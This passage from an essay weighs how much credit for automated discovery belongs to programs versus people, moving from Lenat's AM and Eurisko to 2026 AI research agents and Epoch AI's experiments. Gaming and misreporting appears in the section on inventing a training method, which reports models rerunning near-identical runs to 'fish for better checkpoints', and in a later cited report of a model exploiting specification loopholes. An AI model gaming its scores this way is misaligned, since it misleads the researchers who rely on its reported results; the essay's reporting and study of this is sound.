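The last two answers matter most for dividing the credit. The thesis lists 243 short rules in English, each general enough to judge separately. The program contained fewer, larger pieces of code, so a reader of the thesis could not tell whether each rule worked by itself or only alongside the others Lenat had combined it with.

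Lenat also wrote in the draft that a basic source of AM's power was its ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs. He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming, and he referred readers to his earlier papers for the details. This account supports his defence that the hacks contained no mathematics, but in giving it he also conceded that the list of heuristics left out an important part of the explanation.

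Lenat was unhappy to be defending a seven-year-old program and wished his critics had chosen someone else's, but he strongly agreed with the lesson they drew. He set out to answer most of their questions, small and large, and left their plea for better reporting standards alone.

Lenat and Brown published their own account directly after Ritchie and Hanna's article, in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AM worked because short Lisp programs often express mathematical ideas. If they were right, the credit shouldn't be divided only between the operator and the program, because some of it belongs to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and to the mathematicians whose notation it borrowed.

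### The experiments nobody ran

Three years later the causes of AM's success were still in dispute. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to a computer science mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors. They had first credited AM's heuristics, then credited its representation, and finally blamed its limits on a lack of everyday knowledge. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously. He called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and new, but a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it worked or why it stopped.

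He was testing a fourth explanation himself. He suspected that AM's ways of creating concepts produced so many interesting ones that almost any search would have found them. The heuristics would then have sped up the search without being essential to it. In his terms, a search without them would take polynomially more work, rather than exponentially more.

A typical AM run had about 200 tasks and took an hour of processor time. If a search without heuristics needed the square of that number, it would run 40,000 tasks in about 200 hours, which is slow but possible. If it needed 2²⁰⁰ tasks, no computer could finish it.

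Dietterich already had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen had written a set of operators that found many of AM's concepts by brute force, including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. The program did not alter the internal code of its starting concepts, which counts against the idea that AM depended on small changes to Lisp programs. However, Dietterich's list of the program's discoveries does not include primes or unique factorisation, AM's most admired work.

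When Lenat gave AM's concepts equal starting Worths, AM made its discoveries more slowly but still made them, which fits Dietterich's explanation fairly well. But AM kept its heuristics in that run, so the result shows only that the initial priorities were not essential.

If Dietterich was right, Lenat deserves most of the credit for AM's early results, because he chose the operations for making concepts. He would also get much of the credit if the heuristics were essential, because he wrote those too. Which explanation is right matters more for deciding what another researcher should copy than for deciding how much Lenat contributed.

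### What the recovered code can settle

Ritchie and Hanna had to guess how AM worked from its description. Researchers can now read the program. White_Flame found it by searching for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis, where he also advised readers which files to take "if you want to steal AM". Lenat had told people who asked about the programs in recent decades that he kept no copy.

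Researchers can use the code to settle several of the old disputes. They can count the rules, see which ones Lenat combined, and look for steps that apply to only one discovery. The code might also show why two careful accounts differ on how AM reached the primes. In Lenat's printed session, AM looks for numbers with very few divisors. Haase writes that AM found that some factorisations were pairs, then looked for the numbers that had them. Both could be right, since AM often reached a concept by more than one route.

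Some people doubted that Eurisko ever worked as Lenat described, because he refused to share it. That doubt is harder to maintain now that seveno4 has run the program, with almost no changes, on Medley Interlisp, the revived Lisp system. But seveno4's instructions do not include results, so they don't show whether Eurisko could design a winning fleet.

The files also come from different dates. According to white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the newest copy of one of AM's main files is much later than the rest, and the program may need an older copy to work. Another file named in the thesis had since become two files. Anyone who runs the newest files and gets different results from the thesis will not know whether Lenat exaggerated or the program had changed.

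The problem is larger for Eurisko because it changed itself as it ran. Lisp programmers can save a memory image, a snapshot of everything in the program's memory, including rules it has made or changed. One person who reports having worked with Lenat recalled an image that stayed in continuous use for three years. If Eurisko's best rules existed only in an image like that, the source files would contain only the program Lenat wrote, not the version that won the tournament.

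The recovered files include some related to Traveller, mixed in with others. Eurisko recorded whether a person or a heuristic created each concept, so a complete set of its concepts would allow a rough count of how many each created. The count would omit the rules Lenat deleted and wouldn't show why he kept the others.

### Repeating the Traveller win

A more direct test would be to design a winning fleet again without Eurisko. One proposal, from the online discussion about replicating the win, is to do this with ordinary machine-learning and evolutionary methods. It rests on a suspicion that the win revealed more about the game than about the program. If the choice of ships decides most battles, anyone who could simulate thousands of battles might have beaten people who worked by hand.

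Commenters suggested two further advantages unrelated to Eurisko's heuristics. A computer could roll the dice and keep the records, which made it easy to try far more battles. Lenat was also playing to win, while most players treated the tournament more like a role-playing game.

Nobody in the discussion reported having done it. One obstacle is finding opponents. The person who proposed it found no sign that the tournament was still running, and thought an archive of past entries would help. A new program could fight the published list of Eurisko's 1981 ships, but it should not have access to that list until the end, because designing a fleet to beat a known opponent is much easier than designing one to beat unknown opponents.

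If a simple evolutionary search produced an equally strong fleet, Eurisko's heuristics would deserve little of the credit for the 1981 win. Most would go to the simulator, and therefore to Lenat, who had described the game. If the simple search failed, the credit could belong to Eurisko's heuristics or to Lenat's morning reviews, and finding out which would require running Eurisko again without the reviews.

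The 1982 win would also need explaining. A simple search that restarted from scratch might have found a winning fleet under the new rules, but it would have had only about a week to do so.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Scientists had a similar argument about a biological discovery in 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its language model had made the discovery "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system comes from the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial system that became the basis of modern gene editing.

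In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one research brief, to find new systems built around this type of enzyme in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents opened new tasks as they went and worked for 21.5 hours without human input, almost twice as long as Eurisko ran between Lenat's reviews.

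| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Enzyme groups recovered | About 200,000 |
| Candidate partner families scored | 3,564 |
| Reports for people to read | 19 |

The agents used 215.6 million tokens (short pieces of text) over 949 sessions. People could not have read all of that, but they could read 19 reports. An agent made the discovery on a side path, when it noticed the repeats "by eye" while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

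People then tested the system in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the system. He described it in 2022 and later shared his data with Claude, according to Martínez Ron (2026) in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

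Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with the model.

Mestre could be right about who found the system first even if Claude found it independently. Lenat made the same distinction in his thesis, where "new" usually meant new to AM. AM's maximally divisible numbers were still AM's discovery, even though Ramanujan had defined them sixty years earlier. If Claude had learned the pattern from Mestre's work, however, noticing the repeats would have been closer to remembering them. The agent's search of the literature could not rule this out, because Mestre had not published.

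Mestre thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports other scientists' reactions. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems do routine work very well when specialists direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

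Finkelstein's point shows that Anthropic had the expertise to guide the search, but not that anybody used it during those 21.5 hours. If the published account of the run is accurate, Claude chose the lead itself, so "autonomous" is a fair description of that stage.

Bassi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own", which is reasonable only if credit is counted from the start of the search. People chose the type of enzyme, and earlier studies had already identified the particular one in this system. Claude added the row of repeats and the partner gene to what was known. Anthropic's scientists then decided which report to follow up in the laboratory. The company also says that its biology group works on training Claude in biology, a contribution made before the run, much like Lenat's work on AM's heuristics.

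Anthropic could test how much the brief contributed more easily than Lenat could have tested the effect of his reviews of Eurisko, because the whole search took less than a day. It could give the same brief to several new groups of agents and count how many report the system, then repeat this with a brief that does not mention the enzyme. If about as many groups reported the system either way, the choice of enzyme would deserve little credit. Using a model that Anthropic had finished training before Mestre shared his data would also remove the suspicion that Claude learned the answer from him.

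## What the search does without its operator

The most direct way to measure how much a search depends on a person is to remove that person's contribution and run the search again. An operator guides a program during a run by choosing tasks, rejecting results or changing the target. People also contribute before the run by supplying parts such as the starting concepts, the heuristics and the evaluator. A program that does well without guidance during the run can therefore still depend entirely on what people built into it.

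AM made the discoveries in Lenat's thesis without guidance, except that Lenat supplied names and faster algorithms. When he guided it, AM made them two or three times faster, and Lenat reports that it also made a few that it would otherwise have missed. But he chose each step knowing where it would lead. An operator in an unfamiliar field would lack that knowledge and would probably gain less.

### Making AM choose badly

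AM normally ran the top task on its agenda. In one experiment, Lenat made it pick at random from the top 20, so on average it ran about the tenth best. Major discoveries took three times as much processor time, rather than ten times, because the top 20 included many worthwhile tasks and AM wasted little time on the poor ones, whose low priority also gave them small budgets. The average time allowed for a task fell from 30 seconds to 15. If the time AM used fell in proportion, it ran about six times as many tasks for each major discovery.

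When AM alternated between the top task and a random one, it lost less than half its speed. People watching disliked this almost as much as the fully random version, because AM would drop a topic halfway through and return to it a dozen tasks later. Lenat concluded that people judge a program that does something silly half the time much more harshly than one that is merely half as productive. An operator who judges the search by how sensible it looks may therefore step in when it is losing very little.

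In a harsher experiment, Lenat kept every proposed task on the agenda, however poor, gave all the starting concepts a Worth of 200, and had AM choose tasks at random from the whole list. The agenda grew to about 500 tasks, and AM became at least 100 times slower.

| Change to AM | Time per major discovery (normal run = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lenat guides it with hindsight | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Every other task chosen at random | Less than 2 |
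| All starting Worths set to 200 | About 3 |
| Random choice from the top 20 tasks | About 3 |
| All Worths held at 200 throughout | About 5 |
| Random choice from the whole agenda, starting Worths at 200 | At least 100 |

Lenat's guidance during a run improved AM's performance by a factor of three at most, while ignoring the agenda's ratings reduced it by a factor of at least 100. Lenat wrote the heuristics that produced those ratings, so he had given AM most of its direction before the run began.

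In another experiment, Lenat replaced AM's priority formula with a count of the reasons for each task. Tasks with several poor reasons now ranked above tasks with one good reason. AM began with more daring tasks than usual, but it never ran some classes of task, such as checking the examples of a concept, because they had only one or two reasons. The exact form of the formula had mattered little in other tests, but this one showed that it had to account for how good each reason was.

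### Removing and adding what Lenat built in

Even in the run with random choices, heuristics had proposed all 500 tasks. Lenat wrote that without heuristics, AM would have nothing plausible to do.

Lenat never tested the heuristics systematically. He expected to learn little from removing them, since he had added some to fix one specific problem and AM had never used others. He also pointed out that nobody could try every combination. Removing the 250 heuristics one at a time, at an hour a run, would have taken about 250 hours, half the processor time the whole project had used. Removing them cleanly would also have been hard, because many were tangled together in the code.

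Lenat removed one concept, equality, and AM then failed to discover numbers. Removing some other concepts would probably have done less harm. For example, AM reached the primes by a second route. It had found that numbers can be written as sums of smaller numbers, and it had an analogy between addition and multiplication. When it found that some numbers are not the product of two smaller ones, one of its rules collected the exceptions, which are the primes. Removing "divisors of" might therefore only have delayed the discovery of the primes.

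Lenat also added a concept, the Cartesian product, which pairs every member of one set with every member of another. A set of three and a set of two give six pairs, so the operation multiplies the sizes of the sets. AM first found multiplication this way. When it reached multiplication again by other routes, it rated the concept even more highly than usual, and it stayed on the subject for longer. Lenat judged AM "minimally competent". It seemed much less intelligent if he removed any of its knowledge, and slightly more intelligent if he added some.

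For the geometry run, Lenat added concepts but no heuristics, so the run tested whether the existing heuristics worked in a new field. AM found examples of all the new concepts and used the examples to decide what to do next. It kept rediscovering a relation that Lenat called "timberline", in which two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite that angle are parallel. The heuristics therefore worked outside set theory, but only after a person had described the new field.

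Lenat describes ten altered runs and doesn't mention repeating any of them. He began them as a break from writing his thesis, and called them "few in number and quite incomplete". The large effects are probably real, since a hundredfold slowdown is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between a factor of three and a factor of five could easily be, especially where AM was choosing at random. He reports no such experiments for Eurisko, so nobody knows how the Traveller fleet would have turned out without his morning reviews.

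### Lenat's criteria for a suitable field

If a search can run unguided in one field but not in another, an operator would like to know which is which beforehand. In 1983 Lenat listed what makes a field suitable for automated discovery:

- It is little explored. A new field such as chip design offers more easy discoveries than set theory.
- The program can test its ideas, directly or in a simulator. Nobody has explored the biology of other planets, but a program can't run experiments on it.
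- It is too large for people to search by hand, but small enough for heuristics to help. Lenat thought one interesting chip in 500 was about right. One in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s, and one in five would not have required AI.
- It has many useful heuristics and no algorithm that does the whole job. An algorithm may generate candidates, discard bad ones or score the rest, but if it can do all three, heuristics have nothing to add.
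- The representation suits it, so a small change to the written form of an idea usually gives another meaningful idea.

By these criteria, Traveller and three-dimensional chips were the best fields Lenat had tried, and Eurisko made its most valuable discoveries in them. This match is weak support for the criteria, because Lenat derived them from those same successes and failures. He called the argument circular and said that only further work with Eurisko, in new fields and deeper in the old ones, could test it.

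Research on language models should suit automated search well by Lenat's criteria, so it is a fair test. The field is young, most ideas in it can be tried on a computer, and researchers have many rules of thumb but no set procedure for making discoveries.

### Two research questions without an adviser

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

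The original authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus more for computing. People stepped in three times, to repair a software fault, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft. They gave no advice about the research.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to the graders' own early approaches, but objected to what the agents did next.

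The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the rest of the time on a paper arguing that detectors of this kind have no advantage. Both agents had started with their most ambitious ideas, so abandoning ideas too quickly left them with their weakest ones.

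A quick test that misses real effects does most harm when nobody retests the rejected ideas. Suppose one of six ideas would work, but a small experiment detects its effect only 40% of the time. An agent that tests each idea once will discard the good one 60% of the time. If it retests each rejected idea once with a fresh experiment of the same quality, it will discard the good one 36% of the time. The agents had enough money to retest, since each had spent less than half of its $3,000 by the end.

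More criticism did not help either. Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it named many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A person might have told them to drop the approach and return to the question, much as Anthropic's researcher refused to let Claude change targets in the work on AES. The agents failed alone, but nobody ran the two questions with that kind of guidance, so it is unknown how much help they would have needed.

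Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found most of the same faults, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead. Some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

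The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness in ordinary research work. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, none of the newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

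The best average in that later round was 82%, so results like these go out of date fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Inventing a training method

The agents in those studies had no score for the quality of their research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that supplied one. Models had to invent a language-model training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

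GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement. Its score may understate what the underlying model could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention.

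Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method has no effect and the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above the average by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Epoch's researchers had to find these reruns and exclude them.

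Owen and Bye also report results from newer models that had probably seen the missing idea, SDPO, in training. This test is much like Lenat's addition of the Cartesian product. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results.

That last case is the best evidence that these systems abandon ideas too soon, because Fable 5.1 discarded SDPO, which was known to work. The approaches discarded in the study by Kirgis and colleagues might have been worthless.

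The comparison with people favors humans, because Epoch chose SDPO for its success and many human attempts to invent a training method fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count how many matched SDPO. The experiment does show that a model without an adviser can stop making progress even with a score to raise and plenty of computing time.

### Old problems in mathematics

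Lenat's criteria favour new fields over old ones, but AI has had some of its clearest successes on old problems in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum, u(n), grows hardly faster than n itself:

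for every ε > 0, u(n) < n^(1+ε) once n is large enough

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report that month, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

Disproving the conjecture requires a fixed exponent above 1 that arrangements of points keep reaching at ever larger sizes, so one good arrangement is not enough. For example, in a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, about 25 million pairs are exactly √32,045 grid steps apart, because 32,045 is the sum of two squares in eight different ways. If the grid shrinks until that distance equals one unit, it has about 25 million unit distances among n = 1,000,000 points, or about n^1.23. As the grid gets larger, however, the best exponent falls back towards 1.

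A program that counted unit distances would therefore have had an exact score that was almost useless for this problem. The mathematicians could check a finished proof, but a proof checker gives no partial scores to guide a search towards one.

Erdős chose this problem and outside mathematicians judged the answer. To know how much the model did alone in between, one would also need its instructions and a count of its failed attempts. The record is fuller for some other recent work:

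| Work | Who set the problem | What people did during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's attack on AES | Anthropic's researchers | Rejected easy results and a change of target, but supplied no cryptography |
| AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | Mathematicians | Chose the search mode, gave expert advice and repaired evaluators |
| AI co-mathematician | The user, who approves the goals | Can redirect the agents at any time |

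In all this work a person set the problem. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* mentions several Erdős problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, and a person set those too. Erdős had already judged these questions worth asking, and many other mathematicians have agreed about the ones that stayed open for decades. Nobody asked AM about primes or sums of primes, and it arrived at unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture by choosing its own tasks. In that respect AM was less guided than a model that solves a famous problem, although its results were far more elementary.

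Lenat thought a program should look for new fields only until it could match the breadth of human knowledge and the range of human analogies, which explains some of this. A language model comes much closer to that than Eurisko did, so an old field may no longer be such a bad choice. But his criteria don't explain why agents did badly in language-model research, which is a young field.

### Is a reliable evaluator the dividing line?

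Many people would explain this pattern by how easily a program can check its work. It can check mathematics with proofs and engineering with tests, but a research paper has only its readers' opinions to go by. Kirgis and colleagues draw a similar line between tasks that a computer can mark and open-ended research. If this were the whole explanation, searches with a reliable evaluator would succeed without people, and the rest would need them.

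Code that must run fast fits this well. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes a system called TTT-Discover that improved a GPU program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The improved program beat the best human version by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task judged the result genuine and said its strategy was similar to that of the best people "but executed better".

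The same source describes a less favourable case, the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time gives every entrant a clear score. People developed one of the deepest advances, a method called Muon that cut the time by 21%. The AI company Prime Intellect recently had models work without internet access on a research task that also let them improve a score step by step. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Epoch's experiment had the same outcome, so a reliable score helps a program improve on known ideas more than it helps the program find new ones.

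Models also perform very differently with the same evaluator. Prime Intellect found that they differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports on three models that tried to speed up the training of a network to recognise small images with 94% accuracy. Fable 5 did best, both at the task and at exploiting its loopholes. All three models were timed in the same way, so the timing can't explain why Fable 5 did better.

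Some searches have also succeeded without a reliable evaluator. Claude found the CRISPR-like repeats when an agent noticed them while reading raw DNA, with no score to guide it. The unit distance problem is a partial example, because the only dependable check came at the end.

A defender of the evaluator explanation could reply that an evaluator had already shaped the model during training. Developers often train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the attempts that succeed. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that this is a genuine process of selection, in which a model varies its attempts blindly and training keeps what works. A model trained this way could learn to recognise a promising step in a proof before anyone has checked the whole proof. If so, people built the evaluator's judgement into the model beforehand, as Lenat built heuristics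 into AM, and removing the evaluator from the run does not remove its effect.

This reply is plausible for mathematics, which has many training problems with checkable answers. It is harder to apply to the DNA repeats. It also makes the explanation difficult to refute, because almost any success could be attributed to something the model learned in training. A developer could test it by training two versions of a model, one with checked mathematics problems and one without, and giving both the same open problems.

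Some models can even work with a faulty evaluator. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment that gave models a simulator with hidden faults. A few of the strongest measured where the simulator was accurate and adjusted their estimates to match. Older models and open-weight models did not manage this at all. Lenat had argued that a program with a Newtonian simulator could never arrive at Einstein's physics. That still holds if the simulator is the program's only source of evidence, because a program can detect a fault only by comparing the simulator with something else. If it has other evidence, it may be able to find the fault without a person's help.

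The evaluator largely determines whether a person has to check the result. Nobody needed to read TTT-Discover's code closely to learn that it was faster, whereas Epoch's researchers had to go through each model's claims. The evaluator is less useful for predicting whether a search will find anything, which depends more on whether the program generates good ideas and pursues them long enough.

### Counting the decisions people make

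Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic also said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. That fits the training contests, where models improved existing methods but did not replace them.

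OpenAI's example supports the same conclusion. The company says that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose instruction. Sol is also the model that achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Both results can be right, because applying known training methods to a new model is a different task from inventing a new method.

A person who makes only a small share of the decisions can still have a large effect. In the AES project, the researcher sent a handful of substantive messages while Claude and its agents made thousands of choices. But the first of those messages stopped Claude from moving to another target, and without it there might have been no attack. When Lenat chose AM's tasks himself, he made all the decisions about direction and gained a factor of three at most.

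Anthropic could measure the dependence by taking several projects that are about to start, letting Claude decide the direction of half of them, and comparing what each half finds. The projects would have to include some that fail, since a company that tests only its successes can't learn how often a person's refusal to give up wastes the budget.
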